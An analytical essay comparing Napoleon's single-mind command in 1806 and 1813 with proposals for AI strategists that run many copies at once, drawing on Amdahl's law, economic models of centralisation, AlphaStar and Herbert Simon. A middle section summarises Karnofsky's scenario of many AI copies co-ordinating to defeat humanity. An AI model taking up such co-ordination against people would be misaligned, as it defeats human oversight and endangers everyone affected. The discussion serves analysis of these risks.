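# Whether parallel attention would free an AI strategist from the limits of one-mind command

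## How Napoleon's command depended on one mind

Napoleon Bonaparte (1769–1821), a general of the French Republic and from 1804 emperor of the French, led armies across Europe for almost twenty years and made nearly all their important decisions himself. This made his armies very fast while they were of moderate size, but it worked much worse in his last campaigns, when several armies fought at once and far apart. Some writers on artificial intelligence use his case to argue that an AI able to attend to every front at once would keep the speed and avoid his later failures.

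The *command cycle* is the repeated sequence of receiving reports, forming a picture of the situation, deciding, sending orders and seeing them carried out. A *one-mind bottleneck* is the limit on a whole command when its important decisions must pass through one person's attention.

### The cycle as Napoleon ran it

In *Napoleon at Work* (1914), the French colonel Vachee described Napoleon's campaign routine to officers in training. Napoleon usually went to bed at about eight in the evening and got up at one or two in the morning, when the scouting reports reached headquarters. By then an assistant had spread out the best available map, ringed it with candles and marked each corps (a small army with its own infantry, cavalry and guns) with a coloured pin. Napoleon measured distances on the map with a pair of compasses set to the length of a day's march, made his decision and dictated orders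 for daybreak.

The night of 11–12 October 1806, during the war against Prussia, shows the whole cycle. Napoleon got back to the town of Auma at about ten. He thought he might still meet part of the Prussian army east of the river Saale, so at midnight his chief of staff, Marshal Berthier, ordered Marshal Ney to march to Neustadt. Three messages arrived before half past two. Marshal Soult, 16 kilometres away, reported no enemy of importance east of the Saale, and two messages forwarded by Marshal Murat, 29 kilometres away, placed the Prussians around Erfurt, to the west. (They had moved on to Weimar, but the error did no harm.) At three Napoleon cancelled Ney's order. He worked out on paper where each corps would stand on each of the next days, and at four he dictated a general order that turned the army left, towards the Saale. Berthier's office divided it into separate orders and sent them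 between four and five. On average, troops were on the road two hours after their commander received such an order. Two days later the army beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt.

Napoleon compared his brain to a desk with drawers. He would open one, deal with the subject in it, and shut it before opening the next. He was exceptionally good at this *serial* attention, in which he handled one matter at a time.

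Napoleon made the decisions alone. Berthier, his chief of staff, wrote to Soult in 1807, "I am nothing in the army", and told Ney that no one knew the emperor's thought. The marshals commanding the corps were told where to go and roughly where their neighbours were. Napoleon explained more to a few of them in private letters, but most marched without knowing the wider plan. Vachee thought this kept plans secret and left the marshals little room for initiative. It also let mistakes through. During the Jena campaign, Napoleon ordered Murat to cover the plain of Leipzig with all his cavalry, while Berthier told him the same night to send only a few skirmishers there. Murat noticed the contradiction, chose a middle course, and brought part of his cavalry late to Jena.

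*The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) describes how Napoleon sent trusted aides past the chain of command to inspect a corps, a road or a fortress and to check the marshals' reports. The aides observed many places at once, but they all reported back to him. According to *The Command and Control of the Grand Armee* (Durham, 2009), he kept each corps of roughly 28,000 men within a day's march of another, reasoning that no enemy could crush one in a single day. This spacing gave him more time to respond to a surprise.

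Prussia later tried another solution. *The Case of the Prussian General Staff* argues that long shared training of staff officers made up for a supreme commander who could not be everywhere. Vachee reported that by 1870 three section chiefs on the Prussian staff thought so much alike that one could finish an order another had begun without anyone noticing. He admired this but feared that deciding by conference would produce compromises nobody believed in.

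### Autumn 1813

The invasion of Russia in 1812 had destroyed Napoleon's main army. He raised another, largely of conscripts, beat the Russians and Prussians twice in the spring of 1813, and then agreed to a summer armistice. Austria joined his enemies on 12 August, and fighting resumed on the 17th. According to figures collected in Leggiere's *From Berlin to Leipzig* (2003), about 420,000 French and allied troops then faced about 530,000 men in the opposing field armies.

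The coalition had already settled how to fight Napoleon. According to History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*, each of the coalition's three armies was to avoid battle with him in person, threaten his supply lines and attack his marshals. If he marched against one army, it would retreat while the other two closed on his flanks. *Failure in Independent Tactical Command*, by the US Army major Keefe, gives the armies' sizes. Schwarzenberg had 254,000 men in Bohemia, south of Napoleon's base at Dresden. Blücher had 104,000 in Silesia, to the east. Bernadotte, a former French marshal who had become crown prince of Sweden, had 110,000 in front of Berlin, to the north.

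An enemy can exploit serial attention with a plan of this kind. A strategist with *parallel* attention would examine Berlin, Silesia and Bohemia at the same time. In an AI, each of these simultaneous lines of thought is a *thread*. A thread may run inside one model or as a *copy*, a separate running instance of the same model with its own inputs and working memory. The threads' findings would still need *integration*, which means combining them into one picture that can support a decision. Napoleon had to do this when he weighed the threat to Dresden against his chance of catching Blücher.

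Napoleon had first gone east after Blücher, who retreated as agreed. According to History of War's *Battle of the Katzbach, 26 August 1813*, Napoleon learned on 22 August that Schwarzenberg was about to attack Dresden. He turned back with the Guard (his elite reserve) and three corps, and left Marshal Macdonald to hold Blücher. Marshal Oudinot was already marching on Berlin. Five battles followed in fifteen days. The table draws on Keefe and Leggiere, except for the allied strength at Dresden, which comes from Napoleon & Empire's *Battle of Dresden*. Distances are straight lines from Dresden.

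| Battle | French side | Allied side | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossbeeren, 23 August | Oudinot, about 67,000 | Bernadotte, about 52,000 engaged | 150 km north | French retreat; losses about 3,000 against 1,000 |
| Katzbach, 26 August | Macdonald, about 100,000, not all engaged | Blücher, about 86,000 in the field | 165 km east | French collapse; losses 15,000 to 25,000 against 4,000 |
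| Dresden, 26–27 August | Napoleon, outnumbered | Schwarzenberg, 180,000 | at the base | French victory; losses about 10,000 against 30,000 to 38,000 |
| Kulm, 30 August | Vandamme, one corps | Russians and Prussians of Schwarzenberg's army | 40 km south | Vandamme captured; about 15,000 French lost |
| Dennewitz, 6 September | Ney, about 62,000 | Bernadotte, about 45,000 until his reserves arrived | 115 km north-west | French rout; losses about 22,000 against 10,000 |

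At Grossbeeren, Oudinot's three corps advanced through wooded country on separate roads, six to ten kilometres apart, with few tracks between them. A Prussian corps of 38,000 attacked the middle column of 23,000. The right-hand column did not move, and Oudinot, riding with the left, did not know a battle had begun until he arrived and found it lost. He then retreated to Wittenberg, on the Elbe. Leggiere points out that this exposed Macdonald's supply lines and limited how far Napoleon could chase Schwarzenberg after Dresden. This shows the *coupling* between fronts, which is the degree to which the best action on one depends on what is done on another. *Joint planning* means choosing the actions for all fronts together, taking coupling into account.

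Before the battle on the Katzbach, Napoleon summoned Ney to Dresden. He meant Ney alone, but Ney brought his whole corps, which Macdonald was counting on. Macdonald waited 36 hours to get it back, and in that time Blücher turned round and advanced towards him. In effect, two commanders had each committed the same corps. This was a failure of *consistency*, the condition in which decisions made by different threads do not contradict one another or commit the same resource twice. Napoleon's headquarters could fail at it even with only one mind in charge, as Murat's two orders in 1806 had already shown. When the armies met, heavy rain kept most muskets from firing. Macdonald got only about 27,000 of some 67,000 available men into action on the plateau above the river, and floods wrecked his retreat.

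Napoleon won at Dresden on the same two days. Vandamme's corps pursued the beaten army into the hills and was fighting its rearguard at Kulm when a Prussian corps ran into Vandamme's rear.

Early in September Napoleon gave Ney the army that had failed under Oudinot and planned to join him at Luckau for a second march on Berlin. Then Macdonald begged for help, and Napoleon went east instead. Ney, who never heard of the change, set off to meet him and ran into two Prussian corps at Dennewitz. *Latency* is the time between an event in the field and the effect of the commander's response to it, and here it was unlimited because the response never reached Ney. Rickard (2017), in *War of Liberation 1813*, describes Napoleon spending most of the campaign on dashes like this one to support Macdonald. In October the three allied armies came together around Leipzig and drove him out of Germany.

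### Six limits under one name

At least six limits were at work, and only two of them were limits of attention, so the bottleneck of a single mind explains only part of this.

One limit on Napoleon's command was the number of matters he could consider in a day. He could work up to twenty hours, but only on one matter at a time. While he fought at Dresden, he could not also think through Macdonald's crossing of the Katzbach.

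The other limit is the time it takes to read and dictate. According to Andrew Roberts's biography, as quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The Emperor requests, general, that on receipt of this order you will…* (2024), Berthier could keep a clear head through twelve hours of dictation, and Napoleon once sent for him seventeen times in a night. Keefe counted 154 letters of instruction from Napoleon to his marshals, directly or through Berthier, between 1 August and 5 September 1813. That is about four a day, well within what the two men could manage, so dictation alone probably did not hold Napoleon back that August, although he was also governing an empire by letter.

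The remaining four would have met a commander with unlimited attention as well:

- Couriers were slow and sometimes failed to arrive. The armies of 1813 stood several days' march from Dresden, where the corps of 1806 had stood one day apart.
- The marshals were not used to deciding alone. Years of carrying out short orders had prepared them badly for an army of three or four corps.
- Information about the enemy was missing or wrong. Napoleon put Bernadotte at about 60,000 men and Blücher at 50,000 at most, roughly half the true figure in each case.
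- Men, horses and food ran short. The Russian campaign had ruined the cavalry, and by late September Napoleon himself wrote that the army was no longer fed.

### How much command explains

Historians disagree about how far command decided the campaign, and Keefe gives it the most weight. He blames the three marshals' defeats mainly on their inability to control several corps once these were moving, largely because they lacked proper staffs. Napoleon's staff numbered more than 4,500 in 1805, whereas Ney took over his army in 1813 with two or three officers. The evidence is weaker for Oudinot and Macdonald, since Keefe infers Oudinot's lack of an army staff from the absence of any record of one and does not know what staff Macdonald had. Keefe doubts that a shortage of men was the main cause, because he holds that the French could have brought superior numbers to the point of contact in each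 battle. He also rejects the older explanations that Napoleon never taught his marshals the art of war, that he chose the wrong ones and left them without guidance, or, as Napoleon believed, that they had lost their confidence.

If Keefe is right, delegation largely reproduced the one-mind bottleneck at a lower level of command. Ney commanded the whole field at Dennewitz, but he fought beside the corps on his right and saw only what was in front of him. He called Oudinot's corps away from the left just when it could have turned the Prussian flank.

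Leggiere spreads the blame more widely. He mainly blames Napoleon's fixation on Berlin, which diverted troops he needed against the main allied army. He also cites the allied plan and superior numbers, hunger and exhaustion, the choice of mediocre commanders while the able Marshal Davout was in Hamburg, and the lack of a real general staff. Keefe finds Napoleon's orders detailed and clear, while Leggiere finds them ambiguous. Keefe's count of letters does not settle this, because a commander can write often and still be misunderstood. Keefe himself reports that Ney misread the summons to Dresden.

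Napoleon won where he was present and his subordinates lost where he was not, but command alone may not explain the difference, because he took the Guard and three corps with him to Dresden and so had the reserve. The effects of numbers and command are also hard to separate over time. By Leggiere's account, the French had lost 150,000 men within a month of the armistice, with another 50,000 sick, and much of that loss came from the marshals' defeats. At Leipzig Napoleon had about 195,000 men against 365,000, a disadvantage that bad command had helped to create.

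Napoleon's limited attention explains the march on Berlin least well. He settled on it during the armistice, when he had weeks to think and no battle to distract him. If Leggiere is right that it was the central mistake, Napoleon judged wrongly even though he had the time he needed.

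## The claim that an AI could attend to every front at once

In August 1813, while Napoleon was commanding at Dresden, he could send a distant marshal orders, aides or troops, but not his own judgement. Software does not have this limit, because its owner can run the same program in many places at once. Several writers have concluded that a capable enough AI would escape the limits of one-mind command. They were writing about companies, or a possible conflict between AI and humanity, but their reasoning applies fairly directly to command. People who are pessimistic about humanity's chances in such a conflict rely heavily on this argument.

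### A copy in every post

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) asked what an AI or an "upload", a human mind moved into software, would gain by running on a computer. Extra processors would let such a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision, which Sotala compared to having a larger working memory. It could also copy itself. A human worker needs two or three decades of upbringing and training, whereas a copy needs only a computer to run on.

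Sotala expected copies to co-operate better than people do. In a large human group, each member has a reason to leave the common work to the others, and the group spends effort on preventing this. Copies that shared one set of goals and had no self-interest would avoid the problem. They would also misunderstand each other less, because they start out with the same concepts, while people often attach different concepts to the same words. Errors like Ney's misreading of the summons to Dresden should then become rarer. Sotala left open how far digital minds could realise these gains, since that depends on how easily anyone can modify such a mind.

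In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an AI could run at once. He assumed an AI that could do roughly what a person working remotely can do, rather than one far more capable than any human. Training such a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. Sotala estimated only 12,000 copies because he imagined an AI that had to run on hijacked personal computers. Either number is far more than a commander needs, since a few dozen copies would have put one beside every corps commander in the French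 army of 1813.

The pessimists' case is therefore strongest on the supply of attention. It is weaker on coordination, because Karnofsky assumed it. He asked readers to suppose that AIs with human-like abilities work together against humanity, and then argued that they could win.

Dwarkesh Patel described how the coordination might work in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He uses the example of Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, hundreds of products and millions of customers, so he works from filtered reports and a few key meetings. An AI version of him would have a bandwidth "capped only by the number of TPUs you give him to run on" (TPUs are Google's AI chips). Copies of it would replace the company's 30,000 middle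 managers, set the strategy for every product, review every code change and conduct every negotiation.

A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what the copies had learned and send out new ones. Patel expected the copies to exchange their internal representations without putting them into words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He thought Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central mind, which could simulate years of market developments before choosing a plan.

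Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He warned that a large organisation that plans internally also needs an outside check, such as profits and losses, or its plans may drift from reality. In a note, he suggested that AIs might do better if they keep sending each other discrete symbols, because compressing a thought into a message forces the sender to work out what matters.

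When Patel later discussed the essay with Erdil and Besiroglu, he said that bandwidth mattered more than incentives. Erdil largely agreed, but added that human companies may need a single coherent vision partly because their employees' interests differ. He guessed that centrally planning a whole economy would probably not be optimal even with advanced AI, though he did not think anyone had worked through the question in much detail. Besiroglu pointed out that the economy would become more complex as the ability to process information improved, so the planner would also have more to process. Patel said that Apple as it exists today could probably plan the economy of ancient Uruk but could not manage the present world economy. The same could happen in war, since an enemy with similar AI could also act in more places at once.

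### Three designs

These writers move freely between arrangements that work quite differently, and an objection that is serious for one may hardly touch another.

The simplest design uses *separate copies*, one for each front. Each copy reads the reports from its own front, makes its own decisions, and tells the others what it thinks they need to know. Karnofsky's population of AI workers fits this design. The copies start out identical, but their knowledge diverges as soon as they receive different reports. A copy beside Oudinot and a copy beside Macdonald would agree about how to wage war, but within a day they would have different pictures of the campaign. This design is the most prone to inconsistency, because two copies can commit the same corps.

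Under the *single-reader* design, one model reads everything and decides for all fronts, so there are no copies to contradict one another. Besiroglu said in the interview that humans have to process what they observe where they observe it, whereas an AI system could collect data in many places and process it centrally. The design is limited by how reliably the reports arrive and how much the model can take in. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) put the capacity of leading models at 200,000 to a million tokens (pieces of words), or a few hundred to a couple of thousand pages, which is enough for all the letters of instruction that Keefe counted.

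The most ambitious design uses *merging copies*, which work separately and then pool what they have learned, as Patel's copies do when the mega-Sundar absorbs them. If they pool it through written summaries, they remain close to separate copies. They could also exchange internal representations or change the model's weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned.

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) worked out an early version of merging for human brains. Cutting the 200 to 250 million fibres that join the two halves of a brain leaves two minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. They inferred that wiring two brains together would do the reverse and produce one mind that knew everything both had known but could no longer attend to two things at once. To combine several lines of attention with one shared memory, they proposed an artificial extension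 of the cortex. It would keep the momentary activity of each line of thought separate, so that the lines did not interfere, but store what they learned in the same connection strengths, so that each line could use what the others had learned.

They argue for merging memories over talking because people often do not know which part of their knowledge someone else needs. An economist and a physicist may each know half of an important connection, but neither can ask for the other half without suspecting that it exists. Similarly, Oudinot's retreat to Wittenberg exposed Macdonald's supply lines, so news of the retreat mattered on Macdonald's front too. If separate copies of an AI commanded the two fronts, one would have to notice that its news mattered elsewhere and pass it on. A merged memory would already hold both the news of the retreat and the location of the supply lines.

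Sotala and Valpola admitted that they were skipping many technical details and that merging minds might prove harder than they expected. They also warned that an enemy could build a deliberately flawed mind and get it accepted into the group, where its false information or defects would spread. If an AI commander shared every copy's experience with all the others, one deceived copy could mislead every front.

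### Amdahl's law

Under any of these designs, some of the work still has to happen in sequence. *Amdahl's law* describes how much that sequential work limits the speedup from running the rest in parallel. The computer designer Gene Amdahl set out the reasoning in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), and Sotala used the law to qualify his claims about parallel power.

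Suppose that a job takes one thread one hour, and that a fraction f of it consists of pieces that several threads can do at the same time. The remaining 1 − f has to happen step by step. With n threads the divisible part shrinks to f/n, so the whole job takes (1 − f) + f/n hours, and

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If nine tenths of the work is divisible, f is 0.9, and three threads give a speedup of 1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5. As the number of threads n grows, f/n shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/0.1, so no number of threads gives more than a tenfold gain.

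| Threads | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 | f = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91.0 |
| Upper limit | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The values of f here are illustrative, not measured from a headquarters. Reading reports from separate fronts and examining alternative plans are easy to divide among parallel threads, but settling on one picture of the situation and choosing between plans that compete for the same reserve are not. On the night at Auma in 1806, extra threads could have shortened the hour Napoleon spent working out where each corps would stand, and perhaps the hour Berthier's office spent writing out the separate orders, but they could not have brought the messages from Soult and Murat any sooner.

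Sotala also reported the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl, that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems and that most of the growth is in the divisible part. A headquarters might need nine hours to read its reports and one hour to decide. With ten readers, it could finish in 1.9 hours instead of ten. It could also keep to ten hours and have each reader work for nine, covering ninety hours' worth of reports. With one reader, that reading and the decision would take 91 hours, so the work gets done 9.1 times as fast, and the gain rises with each added reader. Parallel attention used this way gives the commander a more detailed picture in the same time.

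The gain depends on deciding still taking one hour when there are ten times as many reports. Gustafson's observation was about computer programs, and the economist Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations use scarce attention, gave reasons to doubt that it holds for decisions.

Coordinating the threads also reduces the speedup. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts Amdahl's law to teams of AI agents by replacing n with nE, where E is an efficiency between 0 and 1. With f = 0.9 and E = 0.5, ten threads give a speedup of 3.6 instead of 5.3. If E stayed at 0.5, twenty threads would restore the speedup to 5.3, and the upper limit would still be tenfold. If E halved each time the number of threads doubled, nE would stay constant and adding threads would gain nothing. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams of language models have fallen well short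 of Amdahl's limit even on highly divisible work.

The law weakens the pessimists' case less than it may seem to, because it covers only time, and a commander might prefer a better decision to a quicker one. An AI might also shorten the sequential part by thinking faster. Sotala calculated that a mind running just 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month of thinking time each year. But he noted that recent advances in computers had mostly added parallel processing power, so parallel attention may be easier to achieve than faster thought.

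### When central control pays

Amdahl's law does not determine who should make the decisions. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the people on the spot should make them, because much of what they know about their own time and place can never reach a central planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a model of this argument and used it to study what AI would change.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as those of a café chain. Each of the three can make an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They first agree on who owns the cafés, then make their efforts, and then share the proceeds. Each party's share is its *Shapley value*, the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties might have joined. Owning a café improves a party's bargaining position, so the choice of owner affects how hard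 each one works.

Two numbers decide the result:

- λ (lambda) is the factor by which joint direction by headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort. It is 1 if coordination adds nothing.
- α (alpha) is the share of that return, between 0 and 1, that a manager could earn without headquarters.

Under central ownership, the part of a manager's reward that comes from working with headquarters grows by the factor λ. Under local ownership it does not grow, but the manager gains something to fall back on, worth α. The Shapley value gives these parts weights of 1/6 and 1/2. Managers therefore work harder under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

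λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters works at least as hard when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. If a manager can achieve nothing alone, α = 0 and any gain from coordination is enough. If α is 0.5, coordination has to multiply returns by more than 2.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can still be better when λ is smaller.

Hayek's objection amounts to a restriction on what headquarters can own. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, and the café is worthless without it, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café and local ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI lifts this restriction by turning local knowledge into transferable data. Sales records now reveal a neighbourhood's tastes, and AI can extract skilled workers' habits from recordings of their work. Once the knowledge can be transferred,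 the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

The other effect of AI is on the one-mind bottleneck itself. Suppose there are N managers and headquarters can process the affairs of only K of them in time to act. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten corps and α at 0.5, a commander who can deal with one corps per decision (K = 1) needs coordination to multiply results about sixteenfold before this condition guarantees that central control is worthwhile. Parallel attention is supposed to increase K, which would lower the threshold to 3.2 at K = 5 and 1.6 at K = 10.

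Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of the trend in retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples, and the company's co-founder said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Napoleon's marshals had much the same job. The share of American retail sales going to the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This rise fits the model, but it could have had other causes.

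The model fits an army only loosely because it concerns effort and ownership, and a marshal does not own his corps. It also applies the same λ to every combination of assets and lets headquarters collect the gain as soon as it has processed them, so it assumes that integration and joint planning succeed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name forces that would keep some decisions local, including slow communication and rare situations for which an AI has little data. Both are common in war, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that better AI may narrow the gap.

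The economist Avi Goldfarb replied in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that the same tools also strengthen the people making local decisions, because knowledge can move outwards from the centre too. In a restaurant chain, much of the expertise, for example in marketing and supply, sits at headquarters, and many local decisions already follow a manual. If AI gives a restaurant owner the forecasting and planning skills of a large company, the owner may no longer need headquarters. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it. He also expects the technology to spread quickly, as the internet did, so it would not be limited to headquarters.

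Brynjolfsson and Hitzig already accept that knowledge flowing out from the centre can make local control workable where it was not before, but they hold that the centre keeps its advantage where the parts depend strongly on each other. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how interdependent the parts are, and in 1813 the fronts were strongly interdependent. Still, Goldfarb's reply fits Keefe's explanation of the marshals' defeats, since an AI could have given Ney a proper staff without any copy of the emperor.

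### AlphaStar and the moving camera

The video game StarCraft II provided an early test of how much it helps to see everything at once. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map too large for the screen. A player sees a rough overview and one area in detail, and has to move a camera to look closely anywhere else. Enemy units stay hidden until the player's own units spot them.

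DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a program that the AI laboratory built for this game. AlphaStar was a neural network that first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing against a league of other AI players. It beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. It did not need a camera in these matches because it received a list of its own units and all visible enemy units, wherever they were on the map. This makes it an example of the single-reader design.

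To find out how much the wider view had helped, DeepMind trained two new versions of AlphaStar for seven days. One still saw the whole map, while the other had to move a camera and could see details only on its screen. Both passed 7,000 points on DeepMind's internal rating, which put them above the two professionals, and the camera version was almost as strong as the other. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not its view of the map. MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in an exhibition match, but the prototype had trained for only seven days.

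Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage from using a camera in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, versions of the program trained only by imitation won 96% of their games without a camera and 87% with one, so the camera roughly tripled their losses. Because the opponent was weak and the program was at an early stage of training, this is weak evidence about the highest level of play. The final version used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. DeepMind reported in October 2019 that it ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached the game's top league with each of the three playable races.

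The results suggest that seeing the whole map helps, but that a skilled player can make up for most of what a camera hides. The advantage may be larger in war, because the camera version was never as blind as Napoleon was at Dresden. It kept the overview map and could select its own units anywhere. Moving the camera also took very little time, while Napoleon needed days to travel between fronts.

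The version of AlphaStar without a camera may not have made full use of its view either. It shifted its focus about thirty times a minute, much as the professionals did, perhaps because it had learned from human games. It also issued its actions one after another. The AlphaStar matches therefore tested a wide view combined with serial action, and we can't infer from them what many copies could achieve by acting independently.

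### 1813 with a copy of Napoleon beside every marshal

Suppose that in August 1813 a copy of Napoleon had ridden with each marshal and corps commander, with couriers still carrying messages between the copies. Every copy would have begun the campaign with knowledge of the whole plan and Napoleon's experience of handling several corps at once.

At Grossbeeren, a copy of Napoleon with the right-hand column could have marched to help the middle column as soon as it learned of the attack, without waiting for Oudinot. On the Katzbach, a copy could have given its full attention to Macdonald's crossing in the rain while the original fought at Dresden. When the summons to Dresden arrived, a copy with Ney would probably have understood that Napoleon wanted Ney alone, and Ney's corps would have stayed with Macdonald.

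The largest change might have come at Dennewitz. Macdonald would already have had a copy of Napoleon beside him in early September, so the emperor himself would have had less reason to go east. He could have joined Ney at Luckau as planned. If the armies had still met at Dennewitz, a copy could have watched the whole field while Ney fought, and it could have left Oudinot's corps in place on the left.

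If Keefe is right that the marshals lost mainly because they could not control several corps, these copies of Napoleon would have removed the main cause of three defeats. They would also have upset the allied plan, because the coalition's generals could no longer have fought a marshal in Napoleon's absence.

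## Herbert Simon on scarce attention and the work of combining reports

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, argued that somebody has to take in every new piece of information. This is a reason to expect that a headquarters with more readers will also have more work in deciding. He also worked out which kinds of help reduce that work.

### What information costs

In a 1971 talk, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", Simon observed that information "consumes the attention of its recipients", so abundant information makes attention scarce. *Information and Attention* quotes the central passages. Most of the time a document takes up is spent by the people who receive it, a point that Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) takes from the same talk. If a clerk spends ten minutes writing a letter and ten marshals spend ten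 minutes each reading it, the reading takes ten times as much time as the writing.

Simon thought designers of information systems should begin with how much information a system would let everybody else ignore, but they usually began with the information it would supply. He proposed a test for any new unit, whether a computer or an office full of people. It saves attention elsewhere only if it takes in more of what others used to receive than it puts out, or, in his words, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". It can do this by storing information that others would otherwise receive, or by turning a large input into an output that takes less time to read.

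AI threads can fail this test as easily as people can. Suppose ten copies of a model each receive 100 reports, each copy from its own front. If each copy forwards everything to the other nine, every copy has to read 1,000 reports, and the total read rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If each copy sends the others a single page, it reads only its own 100 reports and nine pages. The copies then pass Simon's test, but much depends on what they put on the page.

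### Why the bottleneck narrows towards the top

Simon applied the idea to computers in a 1973 paper, *Applying Information Technology to Organization Design*. Simonsen's note for students, *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), reports that Simon thought organisations have enough information but lack the capacity to attend to it. He called attention "the chief bottleneck in organizational activity". In a passage quoted in FMLM's *Leaders know what matters*, he added that the bottleneck gets narrower towards the top of an organisation.

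Simon wanted any new component, human or machine, to put out much less information than it took in, to select and filter information automatically, and to solve problems and evaluate solutions as well as store data. Language models solve problems far better than any computer of 1973. Whether they would ease the bottleneck at the top depends on what causes it.

Senior people may have more to do. *Horizontal or Vertical?* (2026) builds this into a model in which a decision-maker tries to estimate an unknown quantity from two workers' imperfect signals. Everyone has the same total working time, κ (kappa), but the decision-maker can spend only a smaller amount, m̄, in meetings inside the organisation. Napoleon had this problem when he governed an empire by letter while he fought. Copies of an AI strategist could take over its other duties, and m̄ would rise towards κ.

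Simon (1967) argued in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* that people think serially partly because a highly parallel mind would be hard to keep coherent. Copying an AI strategist would not remove this difficulty. Simon imagined a system with two components that work at the same time and leave information for each other in two memories. Before using the other's information, each component needs some indication of how recent it is. The more often the two interact, the more exact their timing has to be. Simon concluded that closely interdependent components need a coordinator, which will itself work serially.

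The same difficulty would arise if one AI thread ran the march on Berlin in 1813, another ran the defence against Blücher in Silesia, and each consulted the other's notes. The Berlin thread might read that Macdonald has Ney's corps and plan around it, even though Ney marched off an hour ago. Some process has to settle the order in which such changes take effect, handling them one at a time. Extra minds at the top therefore need a coordinator above them, which becomes the new bottleneck.

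Simon's argument is one from difficulty, and he was writing about people who try to pat their heads while rubbing their stomachs. In a footnote, he mentioned ARGUS, a highly parallel model of thinking that was not yet far enough along to judge. It seems safe to conclude only that something has to put the actions of closely linked parts in order. AlphaStar fits that conclusion, since it saw the whole map at once but still issued its actions one after another.

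But serial work need not be slow. Simon remarked that any serial system can do many things given enough time, and that an observer who looks only now and then cannot tell it from a parallel one. People are slow serial thinkers. By his estimate, only about seven familiar items can be in play in any tenth of a second, and memorising a pair of nonsense syllables takes about half a minute. A commander who needs ten minutes for each of ten fronts returns to each front every 100 minutes, while an AI that needs one second for each returns every ten seconds. If news from the field arrives once an hour, an enemy gains nothing from the AI handling its fronts one at a time.

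Simon also described how a serial mind can serve many needs. It can queue them, as long as they take up a small share of its time and appear well before they become urgent. For emergencies it needs a noticing process that runs alongside the main work and can interrupt it. Napoleon's couriers did this for him on 22 August 1813, when the news about Schwarzenberg stopped his pursuit of Blücher. An AI command could keep a thread watching each front, able to interrupt, and leave the decisions to one fast serial process. There can be any number of watchers, because they do not have to agree with one another.

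### Reading and settling

So far, "attention" has meant two different things. One is the capacity to read, compare and think through incoming reports, and computing power can supply as much of that as a commander will pay for. The other is an organisation's process for deciding which claim comes first. In early September 1813 Macdonald begged for help in the east while Ney expected the emperor at Luckau. A thousand threads could have studied both claims, but the Guard could march in only one direction. More study would probably have led to a better choice, but somebody would still have had to turn down Macdonald or Ney.

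People sometimes use their limited attention to avoid such choices. *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien's survey of research since Simon, describes a 1963 theory by the organisation scholars Richard Cyert and James March. In this theory, the members of an organisation usually have conflicting goals, but they can avoid having to make them consistent by attending to them in turn, for example by smoothing production first and satisfying customers afterwards.

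Napoleon came close to this when he turned from Ney to Macdonald. A strategist with parallel attention would have seen both claims on the same morning and had no excuse for treating them separately, and Ney might at least have heard that nobody was coming. The strategist would also have had to settle the conflict immediately, by a rule or by judging which front mattered more.

### Dividing the work where the links are weakest

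Dividing the work among threads would achieve little if every front depended on every other, but Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that most complex systems are nearly decomposable. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) defines such a system as a hierarchy in which the interactions within each subsystem greatly exceed those between subsystems. Its parts can be handled separately for most purposes, with an occasional exchange about the few things that connect them.

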